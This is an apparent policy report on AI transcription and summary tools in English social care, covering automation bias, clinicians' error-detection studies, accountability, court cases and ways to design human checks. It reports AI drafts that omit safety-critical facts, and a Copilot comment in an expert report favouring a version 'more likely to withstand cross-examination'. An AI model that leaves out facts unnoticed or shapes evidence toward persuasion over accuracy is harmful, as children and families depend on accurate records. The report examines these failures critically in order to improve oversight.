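These results don't prove that screeners noticed the errors, because a screener who read the records and never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern. But the screeners didn't ignore the tool altogether, because they investigated 71% of the families who belonged in the top band after it arrived, up from 58% before. They seem to have worked around the fault without discovering it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have found it if the tool had displayed the values it was using. The corrected score is only a prediction, so a decision that matches it isn't necessarily right for the child.

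In a 2022 study, Cheng and others found that the county's screeners reduced the score's racial bias by overriding wrong recommendations, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). The racial gap in investigations was narrower when screeners made the decisions. This is good evidence that they didn't simply obey the tool, but it can't show that each override was correct.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, by Kawakami and others, draws on observations of the county's staff and interviews with them. How much staff relied on the score depended on what they knew about a family that the model didn't take into account, what they believed about how the model worked, and how much pressure they felt to agree with the score. Some distrusted the score because it predicted events far in the future, whereas they had to decide whether a child was safe now.

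### Why a summary may be harder to check

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners did well. The screeners had heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The score was also just a number with no explanation. The researchers suspect that screeners given an explanation might have trusted it and stopped reading the records.

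A file summary carries that risk. Owen's two pages read like a family's history and could be mistaken for one, unlike a score of 14. The screener could check a wrong score against a phone call and a set of records, but Owen can check the summary only against the file he hoped to avoid reading. Ruth is much closer to the screener's position because she is editing a draft about her own visit.

### How do social workers check AI drafts?

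The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed social workers and found no shared standard for checking what AI transcription tools produced. According to Local Government Lawyer's summary of the findings, social workers took full responsibility for the tools' output, but their views differed widely on how accurate the tools were and how much oversight they needed. They also disagreed about when it was appropriate to use them.

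That helps to explain why some social workers spent minutes on a check and others spent hours. Some of the variation is reasonable, since a note of a short phone call needs less checking than a full assessment. But when Owen opens an approved note, he can't tell whether Ruth compared it with the transcript or skimmed it in her car. The interviews also can't show how many more errors the slow checkers caught, so a council can't use them to decide how long a check should take.

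In health care, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often changed names, doses and details of tests. They also moved text to other headings and cut repetition. Some of these edits fixed errors and others were a matter of taste. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of how well people check drafts, and it leaves out the errors that nobody corrected.

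Experts may also disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues' paper on AI models that check medical notes cites two 2026 studies by Bergman and others. In one, ten clinicians judged whether an AI checker's warnings were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the other, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the software may have counted things that no clinician would care about. A council that asked its staff to "check for errors" would face the same disagreement unless it said which errors mattered.

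### Tests with known errors

The most direct way to measure how well people check text is to give them text with known errors and count how many they catch. All the tests of this kind cited here come from health care. In a 2025 study by Biro and others, cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the false statements and roughly the same share of the omissions.

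*CARE* (2026), by Bedi and colleagues, tested software that highlights likely errors in medical summaries. Three clinicians read each summary next to its source, marked important sentences that the summary had left out, and edited it. They saw the software's highlights for a random subset of the documents. The main measure counted an omission as found if either the clinician or the software marked it, so the highlights were almost bound to improve the result. A more informative result is that all three clinicians also marked more of the true omissions themselves when they had the highlights.

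Even so, they removed or rewrote only 56% of the fabricated sentences with the software's help. They marked about half of the sentences it had highlighted as omissions. They may have judged the rest unimportant, or left them to the software. The study had only three readers, too few to show which.

Fox and colleagues also cite MEDEC, a collection of medical texts that each contain one wrong statement or none, and a study by Shen and others of whether radiologists noticed missing words that could be inferred from the rest of the text.

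| Test | What people checked | False statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and others | AI-drafted messages to patients | About a quarter to a third caught | About a quarter to a third caught |
| *CARE* | AI summaries, with the source alongside | 56% removed or rewritten, with software highlights | 50.4% caught, according to Fox and colleagues |
| Shen and others | Text with words missing | No figure | 61.8% caught on average, ranging from 42% to 92% |
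| MEDEC | Texts with one wrong statement or none | Two doctors judged 81% and 69% of texts correctly | None in the texts |

Surprisingly, doctors in the first test found omissions no harder to catch than false statements. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other health care, suggests that omissions may be harder to spot. Both could be true. A doctor knows what a reply about chest pain should contain, so a missing warning may stand out. Owen would have no reason to expect a sentence about a grandmother's Saturday shifts, and might not notice if it were missing.

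People can do much better than these tests suggest. *For the record* also reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is the most encouraging result here, but it may not apply to AI drafts. A language model's mistakes usually read smoothly, so they may be harder to notice than misheard words, which often turn a sentence into nonsense.

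Planted errors can also be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* looked at errors that arose naturally in 50 AI drafts. One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six doctors who worked from it removed the statement, and the least experienced left it in.

The same audit found six omissions in the AI drafts. When the six doctors wrote notes on those cases without AI, 21 of their 36 notes left out the item the AI had missed. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items weren't critical. But the other 15 notes included the item, so a doctor who accepted the AI draft could lose something she would have written down herself. The comparison doesn't show whether doctors who used the drafts put the missing items back.

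A fairly good check still leaves many incomplete notes in the files. Suppose 154 of every 1,000 drafts leave out something that matters, the rate Fox and colleagues found for three medical recording tools. If caseworkers catch 30% of these, 108 incomplete notes remain. A manager who caught 30% of the rest would leave about 76, but she would probably catch fewer because she wasn't at the visit.

### What makes errors easier to catch?

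Delay should make omissions much harder to spot, because by Friday Ruth may have made ten more visits. No published study appears to have measured how quickly social workers lose the ability to notice what a draft leaves out. If Ruth reads a fluent account of the visit before recalling it herself, she may also later remember the draft instead of the conversation. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it with case notes.

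The evidence on workload is better. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research that links time pressure and complex tasks to overreliance on software. A caseworker with fifteen families and a conference tomorrow faces both. The same research found less automation bias among people who expected to answer for their decisions. Social workers already answer for theirs, so accountability may protect them more than it protects laboratory volunteers.

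Experience probably helps caseworkers catch mistakes, though there is little evidence on AI drafts. The emergency study had only one doctor at the lowest experience level, who might have missed the splint for some other reason. Experience can also make people too confident, and De-Arteaga and colleagues review research that lists both experience and confidence as influences on automation bias.

Source links make it quicker to check a statement, but the clinicians in *CARE* had the entire source in front of them and still caught only about half the omissions. Fox and colleagues call that detection rate an optimistic upper bound.

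Caseworkers might resist a wrong output better if they form their own view before seeing it. A small exercise by Fox and colleagues shows why this is hard to judge. A doctor on their team graded the importance of 24 facts in eight minutes, without seeing the software's grades. The software had graded ten of these facts as critical and flagged notes because of them. The doctor agreed about only one of the ten at first, but about six after reading the software's reasons. One of the 24 facts was a cough, which looks minor until it is read alongside signs of a blood clot in the leg.

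The doctor may have rushed the first set of grades and then corrected real mistakes, or may have deferred to the machine's confident output. The researchers had the first set, so they could at least see how much the grades changed. But if Ruth reads the draft before deciding what mattered in the visit, neither she nor her manager can know what she would have thought without it.

### Can human oversight make a bad tool look safe?

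Many laws and policies let governments use algorithms as long as a person oversees the decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that legislators have come to treat this oversight as what makes an algorithm acceptable, without properly examining whether it works. If people can't provide the oversight the rules expect, the requirement reduces scrutiny of the algorithm and leaves its faults in place.

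If a council accepts suppliers' assurance that a social worker reviews every AI draft, it has less reason to ask how often the drafts leave something out or how often its staff notice. Staff could be missing many omissions without anyone finding out.

The best evidence against Green's argument comes from child welfare. For over a year, the Allegheny screeners limited the damage from a faulty score. In the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills, hospital admissions for injury fell when teams could see a score and were free to disagree with it. The score also influenced the workers. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score may have replaced stereotypes that workers would otherwise have used when judging referrals about Black children.

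This evidence shows that oversight can work, which is compatible with Green's argument because he objects to assuming that it works everywhere. The Colorado teams discussed each referral with colleagues, and the Allegheny screeners had the original records and could overrule the score, though sometimes only with a supervisor's approval. A caseworker who approves five drafts at the end of a long day has the same formal authority but much less chance to use it. Green's argument also doesn't favour letting the software decide alone, since that would remove the people who corrected the Allegheny scores.

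### Will caseworkers lose their skills?

Writing a case note is partly a way of thinking about the visit. When Ruth types up the June visit, she has to decide whether to include Callum's remark about breakfast, and may then realise that a man who makes breakfast has probably stayed the night. If she edits a draft instead, the software has already made a first selection of what to include, and she may never think about the remark.

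Reading old notes can teach a caseworker things that a summary leaves out. After reading 75 notes, Owen would know how Joanne talks when things are going well and which visits she tends to cancel, so he could notice when something was out of character. With only a summary, even an accurate one, he might be less able to interpret the next visit.

On the other hand, plenty of paperwork involves no analysis and teaches caseworkers nothing, such as copying a child's date of birth and school into a fourth form, or typing up a visit at ten at night from half-legible notes. If a tool takes over that work and Ruth spends the time discussing Callum with her manager, her judgement might improve. The effect probably depends on which tasks the tool replaces and how caseworkers use the time it saves.

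No published study appears to have measured whether social workers' analysis gets worse after they start using these tools, so the concern rests mostly on argument. For example, a speaker at a CELCIS webinar raised the fair question of whether AI can coexist with ways of working that require critical thinking.

The concern is most serious for students and new staff. Ruth had written hundreds of notes before she used a recording tool, so she knows what a good note contains. A student who has only edited drafts may not know what to look for. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same concern about screeners who start work after a score is in place. The screeners in their study had learned to interpret the raw records without one. A student's own note, however clumsy, also shows her supervisor how she reasoned about a family. If she submits a polished AI draft instead, the supervisor may not notice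 that she hasn't done that reasoning.

Researchers could test this without putting any family at risk. They could show students recordings of the same simulated visits over a term, with half writing their own notes and half editing AI drafts. At the end, both groups would assess a new family without AI, and experienced caseworkers would mark the assessments without knowing which group each student was in.

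## Who is accountable, and what do regulators and courts require?

On 20 November 2026, the Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care published England's first national guidance on AI covering both children's and adults' social care. It has a main document, aimed mostly at councils, and a quick guide for practitioners. The Department of Health and Social Care describes it as a single national reference point, with principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. In practice, Owen needs to know whether professional oversight means reading the two-page summary carefully or reading the file behind it.

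The guidance is non-statutory, so a council can depart from it more freely than from statutory guidance, which it must follow unless it has a good reason not to. An ombudsman or a court might still ask why the council departed from it. The binding duties come from data protection law, professional regulation and court rules, most of which were written without AI summaries in mind.

Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said at the launch that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". This is a useful shift, because much of the earlier advice focused on what individual workers should do. For example, the Department of Health and Social Care said in its September guidance for care providers that a member of care staff must check any care plan that AI helps to write. It also said there was limited evidence that generative AI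 could produce truly personalised plans.

### Who answers for an error?

Suppose Owen's summary omits the health visitor's letter, the October conference ends the plan and Dean then hurts Callum. Three parties share responsibility.

| Who | Responsible for | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | The notes and reports he approves, and his own professional judgements | His employer and the professional regulator |
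| Council | Choosing and testing the tool, training staff, giving them time to check, using clients' data lawfully | Courts, the ombudsman, inspectors and the data protection regulator |
| Supplier | Keeping the promises in its contract and protecting the data it handles | The council, and the data protection regulator |

The family would normally sue the council rather than Owen, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work. They might not succeed, because English courts recognise that a council owed a child a duty of care in child protection work only in limited circumstances. The family could also bring a human rights claim. Owen could lose his job or his registration whatever happened in court.

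In conference slides, Blackmore (2026) of Social Work England, the profession's regulator in England, says social workers are responsible for the accuracy and reliability of their case recordings and for how they use AI. Blackmore also calls for governance by employers and at national level. However, according to the slides, 86% of social workers who graduated in the past five years had no specific preparation for using AI during their training. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* also found that awareness of bias in commercial AI models was low.

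Scotland's regulator, the SSSC, is blunter. Its *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) tells workers, "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." It says they should check AI recommendations before acting on them, report any inaccuracies to a manager straight away, and never use AI as their only source of information when supporting people. If Owen read only his AI summary before the conference, he would break that last rule even if every sentence in the summary was true.

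The British Association of Social Workers (BASW), the professional association, has published practice guidance. According to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, the guidance warns about bias, particularly in general-purpose tools, and about fabrications and missing context. Luke Geoghegan, BASW's head of policy and research, said social workers would come across AI when looking things up online, even if their employers hadn't introduced it.

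The Ada Lovelace Institute objects that individual social workers carry the liability for tools they didn't choose. Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* that the social workers interviewed didn't agree on who was responsible for oversight. A social worker can refuse to approve a bad draft, but she can't measure how often the tool omits a child's remark, change how long the council keeps recordings, reduce her caseload or choose a better product. Social Work England's research found that tools designed for social work cost too much for many providers, so a worker's exposure to errors may depend on her employer's budget.

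When the draft describes a visit, employers can reasonably answer that Ruth was there and her manager was not, so only she can tell whether it is true. If the council took over responsibility for the draft's contents, she would have less reason to check it. Suppliers can add that they have never met the family, and that the council chooses the headings that shape the draft.

Some suppliers accept a continuing role. System C's *AI in social care* argues that councils shouldn't treat introducing a tool as a one-off event, and that oversight needs legal, governance and information management staff as well as practitioners. The company also claims that FormFlow supports data capture "without generating or inferring assessment content". A council that relies on this claim would be safer writing it into the contract with an agreed test, because it would struggle to enforce a statement on a marketing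 page.

The employers' argument is much weaker for a summary of an old file. Owen wasn't at any of Ruth's visits, and he asked for the summary because he hadn't read the notes. He can answer for how he used it, but only the council can find out how much its summaries leave out before it offers them to staff. If the council hasn't tested them, it bears more of the blame for the missing letter than he does.

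Governments and inspectors could press councils on this. The Scottish Government's *Interim Guidance on the use of AI in health and social care* (2026) encourages every organisation to set up a multidisciplinary AI oversight group. In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and adult social care, sets out principles of good use for providers in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*. The CQC supports AI where it benefits people and makes services more effective.

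### The Cornwall judgment

In September 2026 a family court judge in Truro heard applications for care orders on three children. The court had already found that their parents had subjected two of them and an older sibling to extensive physical abuse. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) describes the case, *Cornwall County Council v M* [2026] EWFC 306. An independent social worker had submitted five parenting and kinship assessments, including follow-up reports. Courts usually give such an expert's conclusions considerably more weight than those of the council's own social workers.

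Her first report didn't mention AI. When questioned, she said she had used Copilot to organise information and help with drafting, had checked all the content and took full professional responsibility. But two of her later reports contained Copilot's comments on its own work. One comment was that a version was about half the length and "more likely to withstand cross-examination". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI* (2026) adds that she told the court Copilot had generated all of one report from her notes. She maintained that the opinions were hers.

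Judge Flexman saw no significant issue with using Copilot in a closed system to transcribe conversations or correct grammar and spelling, but he was concerned that it had produced the analysis, subheadings and structure of a report. After hearing her give evidence, he found that the report didn't sound like her, which left a significant gap between her opinion and the document before the court. He accepted that the source material was hers and that it isn't always easy to tell help with presentation from AI authorship. He concluded from the leftover comments that nobody had adequately supervised the contents.

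He couldn't place significant weight on her evidence, partly because of the AI use and partly because he found that her written and oral evidence lacked rigour and clarity of thought. It is unclear how much weight a well-argued report would have lost if Copilot had written it in the same way.

The judge relied on rules for experts, who must identify anyone else who carried out a test, examination or interview for the report. He thought AI could resemble such a third party, depending on its role. Those rules don't cover Ruth's statements as a council social worker, and he mentioned no problems with the council's reports. But judges decide how much weight to give any evidence, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects his approach to apply more widely. A barrister could ask Ruth which sentences of her analysis she wrote herself.

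The leftover comments were also unusually easy to spot. A reader would have been less likely to notice a fabricated remark by a child, or the omission of a real one, because nothing in the report would have looked out of place.

The judge also considered guidance from the Academy of Experts, a professional body for expert witnesses. It classes using AI to generate a report's substantive content as high risk, and advises experts to tell their instructing solicitors beforehand. It classes using AI to summarise information as low risk, and experts may not need to disclose it. That low rating is hard to reconcile with the medical studies in which AI summaries often left out important facts. An expert who wrote the whole report herself but relied on an AI summary of a long council file might not disclose the summary, and might never learn about Dean at the door.

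Courts may have little idea how much of their evidence has passed through AI. According to a lecture published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), court documents frequently contain AI-generated content, partly because social workers use transcription tools. The Transparency Project points out that a social worker giving evidence months later may struggle to recognise the AI's account of a meeting, especially if she didn't review it at the time.

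Playing the original recording, if it still exists, would be the obvious way to settle a dispute over what was said. Legal Futures reports that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service stress the importance of keeping original audio when they use AI transcription in criminal cases. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to agree standards for family cases, which would have to balance keeping the evidence against privacy and the cost of storage. JUSTICE's deputy legal director, Ellen Lefley, thinks it is unrealistic to expect suppliers to change how they design their tools unprompted.

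Civil courts may soon require more disclosure about the use of AI in evidence. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) describes recommendations by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. Experts would have to declare when AI had done so. The proposals are for civil cases, but suppose the family courts adopted a similar rule. If Ruth wrote her statement herself but relied on 30 case notes that AI had drafted, she could truthfully declare that AI hadn't written the statement, but it would be harder for her to say that AI hadn't influenced it.

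The instructions a worker gives to an AI tool could become evidence too. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) discusses a criminal case in which a police officer gave Copilot a victim's interview and told it to write the most impactful statement possible and to aim for the highest sentence. The statement drew on what the victim had said, yet the Court of Appeal issued a stark warning about such use of AI. A social worker who asked for a statement "that shows the children must be removed" would invite the same criticism, even if every fact in it came from the file.

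Family courts don't object to AI summaries as such. The Law Gazette reports that Judge Hesford used a secure judicial version of Copilot to produce two simpler versions of a ruling, one of them in bullet points, for parents with learning and cognitive difficulties. All the parties agreed, and the full judgment remained available. Because she had made the ruling herself, she was far better placed to check the simpler versions than Owen was to check his summary.

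### When must a person make the decision?

UK data protection law has special rules for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, as refusing a disabled man home care would. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally relaxed these rules, but organisations must still tell the person about the decision, let them challenge it and give them access to a human who can intervene.

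Stricter limits remain for fully automated decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. The council needs either the person's explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest. Nearly every social care file contains health information, so a council would rarely find it easy to justify making such a decision about a client.

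Most councils will say that they don't make decisions without meaningful human involvement. Stockport Council's *AI and automated tools* commits the council to involving a real person when it uses AI for important decisions, and to having an authorised officer check when an automated process helps with a decision. Whether that satisfies the law depends on what the officer does. A duty worker who reads a referral, looks up the family's history and sometimes overrules the software is meaningfully involved, but one who approves sixty recommendations an hour probably isn't.

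Owen's summary would almost certainly fall outside these rules. The people at the October conference discuss the Whitlocks and make the decision themselves, so the law treats it as a human decision even if an omission in the summary determined the result. General duties still apply, including the duty to keep personal data accurate, but nobody has to offer Joanne a human review of the decision.

The law is less clear when an agent ranks a caseload. If the agent lists five families for Owen to see and places the Whitlocks eleventh, no person has considered whether they can wait until next week. A court might find that the ranking was a significant automated decision, or that it wasn't a decision at all. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. UK courts don't have to follow that ruling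 but may take it into account.

The EU AI Act regulates the tools themselves. It doesn't bind an English council working with families in England, though a British supplier would have to comply if it sold the same product in Ireland. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. Software that assesses whether an older person is eligible for home care would fit. Software that ranks child protection referrals fits less clearly, because a family under investigation hasn't applied for a benefit or service.

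High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The oversight rules explicitly mention automation bias and require the people overseeing a system to have suitable training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list.

A supplier can avoid the high-risk category if its system poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and meets at least one of four conditions. One condition is that the system only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The Act's introductory text gives file handling as an example, including indexing, searching, and processing text and speech. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically using their data to evaluate characteristics such as their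 behaviour or reliability.

A plain transcription or search tool probably qualifies for the exemption. A summariser arguably does too, since it processes text before someone else makes an assessment. But if a manager decides how much home care a woman gets after reading only the summary, it is hard to argue that the summary had no material influence on the decision. A tool that adds "medium risk" or describes a parent as increasingly unreliable goes further, because it evaluates the person and may well be profiling them. One product labelled "summary" could therefore be exempt while another is not. The supplier first assesses whether its tool is exempt and has to document that assessment, so a council buying the tool should ask to read it.

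Rules elsewhere cover more systems that are only partly automated. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. Federal departments must rate a system's likely impact on a four-level scale, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels. The directive doesn't bind provincial child welfare services, such as the Toronto agency that Moon and colleagues studied.

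From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations it covers to disclose in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. They must also disclose if the program does something "substantially and directly related" to making such a decision. An influential AI summary could meet that test even if a person makes the decision. State child protection departments mostly come under state privacy laws instead, as in Victoria, where the information commissioner ordered the block on ChatGPT.

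### What can clients know, refuse and correct?

When Ruth asks to record their conversation on her phone, Joanne knows that Ruth's report could affect whether she keeps her children. Joanne may agree because she fears that refusing will look like hiding something. In the summer of 2026, Lacey discussed consent, mental capacity and professional accountability, among other subjects, with councils and suppliers.

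In data protection law, consent is one of several grounds for using personal data, and it counts only if the person gives it freely. Someone in Joanne's position can't easily do that, so councils generally rely on their public duties instead. Social workers may still ask permission out of respect, and the SSSC tells them to be open about AI and to get consent before using it in a person's care. A council could therefore have a legal ground to record Joanne even if she says no, while its staff have a professional reason to stop. Joanne has a real choice only if Ruth can take notes by hand and doesn't write down the refusal as a lack of cooperation.

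One person's consent doesn't cover everyone in the room. Callum is seven, so a parent would normally agree on his behalf, but here that parent may benefit from what he leaves unsaid. His grandmother may walk in halfway through. SSSC adapted its principles from Social Care Wales' *AI guide for social care in Wales* (2025), which includes advice on getting informed consent to AI tools. Read literally, SSSC's rule would also apply when Owen asks for a summary in September, but by then nobody is likely to think of asking Joanne for consent.

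Mental capacity complicates consent in adult services. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, staff must assume that an adult can make a decision unless they establish otherwise, and must consider each decision separately. A man with dementia may be able to choose his lunch but not to understand that a company's software will process his words. If he can't decide about the recording, staff must act in his best interests, and saving them time isn't enough to justify recording him. This is particularly awkward when the meeting is meant to assess his capacity, because the social worker has to decide about recording before she knows the answer.

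There is little research on what clients want. In a national survey published in 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72% of the British public would feel more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it. The survey was about AI in general, and a parent under investigation might feel differently about being recorded at home. Councils could ask clients, but according to Eichler, councils' evaluations have prioritised efficiency over outcomes for people.

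Clients can ask for a copy of the personal data a council holds about them, and the council normally has a month to reply. It may withhold some material, such as when disclosure would reveal another person's information or risk serious harm. Recordings also count as personal data, but if the council deletes them after 30 days, Joanne has to request hers before she has seen the note that would give her a reason to ask. If Owen reads an AI summary before the conference and closes it without saving it, even her full file won't show her what he read.

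The right to correction lets a person have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of their own. Joanne could insist that a note include her explanation for a missed appointment. She can't use this right to remove an honest professional opinion just because she disagrees with it. But the file should show whose opinion it is, because a comment such as "Joanne was evasive" is very hard to challenge if nobody can tell whether it came from Ruth or the software.

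When a council corrects a fact, it must also tell the organisations it shared the fact with, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. If Dean shows that the claim about his drinking began as his mother-in-law's guess, the council should correct its own assessment and minutes and tell the police and the health visitor. Staff can do this only if they can trace where the claim was copied or sent. Callum may need the correction most. He has no reason to check his file for many years, and may then read there that his stepfather drank.

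## How should caseworkers' oversight be organised?

The harder a wrong decision would be to put right, the more closely a caseworker should check the AI output behind it. A quick read is enough for an appointment reminder, but nobody should close a case based only on a summary. No published study appears to have tested a complete oversight arrangement of this kind in social work. The one set out here draws partly on experiments, mostly from outside social work, and partly on official guidance, but much of it rests only on reasoning about how the tools fail.

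The council staff and suppliers who spoke to Lacey widely supported having a "human in the loop", but they asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy team.

### Matching the check to the decision

| What depends on the output | Check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments, reminders, routine letters | Read it once and confirm the name, date and address. | Reasoning |
| A visit note | Compare it with the transcript the same day. Play the recording where exact words matter. | Guidance to check AI output, and medical tests in which reviewers missed many errors |
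| A report that other people will rely on | Open the source behind every statement about safety. | Small experiments on source links |
| Removal, return home, ending a plan, closure, no further action, mental capacity, deprivation of liberty | Read the source itself. | Reasoning, supported by medical studies of omissions |

A letter is routine only if it contains nothing about the family that the recipient doesn't already know. An appointment letter to Joanne is routine, but a referral to a domestic abuse service isn't. Every address needs checking if a letter has more than one recipient.

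The SSSC tells workers to always check AI-generated information, but this only helps if they know what to check it against. For visit notes, the transcript is a better standard than memory, since Ruth may already have forgotten the breakfast remark when she opens the draft. No study cited here has compared the two methods, but the extra half hour of reading seems worthwhile when the note may soon be the only record of what a child said.

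According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judge in the Cornwall case also accepted a sliding scale of AI use, from correcting grammar to writing a whole report. That scale is based on what the software does, but for safety it makes more sense to consider how its output will be used. A two-page summary is low risk when Owen uses it to prepare for a phone call, but high risk when a conference uses it to end a child's plan.

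Owen should therefore read the file before the October conference, because the conference could end the plan. The case notes take about 95 minutes to read, and the letters and police reports add to that. He can still use the summary to find his way around the file.

Some files cover decades, too much to read in full before every decision. A workable rule is for caseworkers to sign and date each full reading, and for the next reader to read everything added since, along with any older court order, medical report or police report that still matters. Owen would then find the order barring Callum's father from contact, however old it was. But he would also miss anything the previous reader overlooked in the older notes.

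If Callum is in immediate danger, however, the council should protect him first and finish the reading before the next decision about where he lives.

The main source of evidence about a person's mental capacity is the person. Suppose that in March a social worker finds that a man with dementia can't manage his savings. In October, a different worker is assessing whether he has the capacity to decide about staying at home, and a summary of his file reads "lacks capacity". The summary leaves out that the March finding was only about his savings. The October worker needs to meet him, explain the choices, and record her questions and his answers in full. She should also read the March assessment to see which decision it covered.

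The same applies to deprivation of liberty, for example when a care home keeps someone who can't consent behind a locked door. The worker should read the home's daily records to find out whether the person has objected or tried to leave, because a summary such as "settled well" could hide both. Lacey's contributors were still unsure whether, when and how AI tools should be used in these decisions. Until that is resolved, a council could reasonably decide not to use AI summaries for them.

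### Why closing a case needs the strictest check

If a council wrongly asks a court to remove Callum, several people have reason to find the mistake. Joanne's lawyer will challenge the evidence, and a judge will read it. If the council wrongly closes the case, Joanne may be relieved and Dean certainly will be. Callum is seven and has no way to appeal. The visits stop, so the next duty worker will read the closing summary with no newer notes to contradict it.

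Marking a referral "no further action" carries the same danger and is based on even less information, since nobody may have met the family. The service usually learns of a mistake only if someone reports the child again or the child is badly hurt, so staff can repeat the same error for years and believe they are doing well.

Before closing the Whitlock case in February, Owen would read the notes added since his full reading in September. There are about 45, which would take roughly an hour to read, and he wrote most of them. He would also ask the school and the health visitor whether anything has changed, because the file won't include anything they haven't reported. His manager would then read the latest letters from other agencies instead of relying on Owen's account.

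The source material for a referral is the caller's own words and any earlier referrals and closing summaries. If these mention violence or a previous plan, the duty worker reads the documents behind them. Checking a referral for a family with no history takes only a few minutes.

This strictness also burdens families. The Canadian agency that worked with Moon and colleagues noted that prolonged involvement is intrusive and stressful and takes caseworkers away from others who need help. The reading takes only an hour, so it should have a deadline, perhaps a week after someone proposes closing the case.

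Software that tracks progress can't replace reading the case notes. Moon and colleagues concluded that their tools failed to detect the case trajectories that require social work judgement to recognise, which is where practitioners would most want support. A row of notes labelled "progress" is a reason to consider closing a case, but Owen still has to find out whether the danger has gone.

### Designs that make omissions visible

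A summary normally gives no sign of what is missing. Several designs could change that, and a council can ask a supplier for all of them.

The most useful may be a list of fixed safety questions that the software must answer or mark "not found". For the Whitlocks, these might include:

- Who has been seen at the house since May, and by whom?
- Which court orders restrict contact with the children?
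- When did a professional last speak to each child alone?
- What does the safety plan depend on, and is it still in place?

With such a list, the model can't leave out a subject unnoticed. The wording matters a great deal, because "Where is Dean living?" is likely to produce Joanne's answer, while "Who has been seen at the house?" should bring up the health visitor's letter. "Not found" must mean only that the software found nothing, and Owen shouldn't read it as "no". A fixed list also misses anything nobody thought to ask, so it should accompany the ordinary summary. The design rests mostly on reasoning, and the nearest evidence is discouraging, since AI checkers that first listed the facts in a medical conversation still failed to detect most of the incomplete notes.

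More research supports the use of source links. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two crowdsourced experiments on a chatbot's claims about data, some of which were deliberately wrong. People appeared to rate the wrong claims as less accurate when those claims came with citations than when they came with computer code or no explanation. This suggests links can help readers doubt a false statement, although the participants weren't caseworkers and the data weren't case records.

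The quality of the link also matters. In a study reported in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight participants used source passages to check AI answers. When the passages were poor or absent, they often went back to keyword search. One passage named a police officer under the heading "Use of force details" but left it unclear whether he had used force or only reported it. A link in Owen's summary should therefore open the whole note at the right line, so he can tell who did what.

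A link may also point to a passage the model never relied on. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes a system that uses AI to link a summary to its source, and which was tried out on patients' medical records. The links are mostly accurate but don't necessarily show how the AI produced the summary. Owen can still use such a link to check whether a statement is true. None of these experiments tested whether links help people notice facts missing from a summary.

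A list of documents the software didn't read is much simpler. An ordinary program can check which documents in the file produced no usable text and list them, for example as "Health visitor's letter, 14 July: scanned, not read." The list should also include partly read documents, such as a police report with one readable page out of twelve. No experiment is needed to justify this list, and a supplier that can't provide it probably doesn't know what its summaries leave out.

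The software should show conflicting statements side by side rather than choose between them. For Joanne and the health visitor, it would show what each said, when they said it and how they knew. Owen would then have to resolve the contradiction or admit that he can't. This recommendation also rests on reasoning rather than evidence, and it works only for conflicts the software detects.

Caseworkers should write down their own concerns before they see the AI's version. Ruth could dictate three sentences in her car, and the software would hold back the draft until she had. If her sentences include "Dean does breakfast" and the draft doesn't, she has found an omission. Owen could read the current plan and list what he needs to know before he opens the summary. Some of Lacey's contributors described practitioners working in the opposite order, using AI-supported summaries after visits to structure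 their reflections. That may help them start writing, but it also lets the software suggest what was important. The only evidence for writing concerns down first is the small medical exercise with one doctor.

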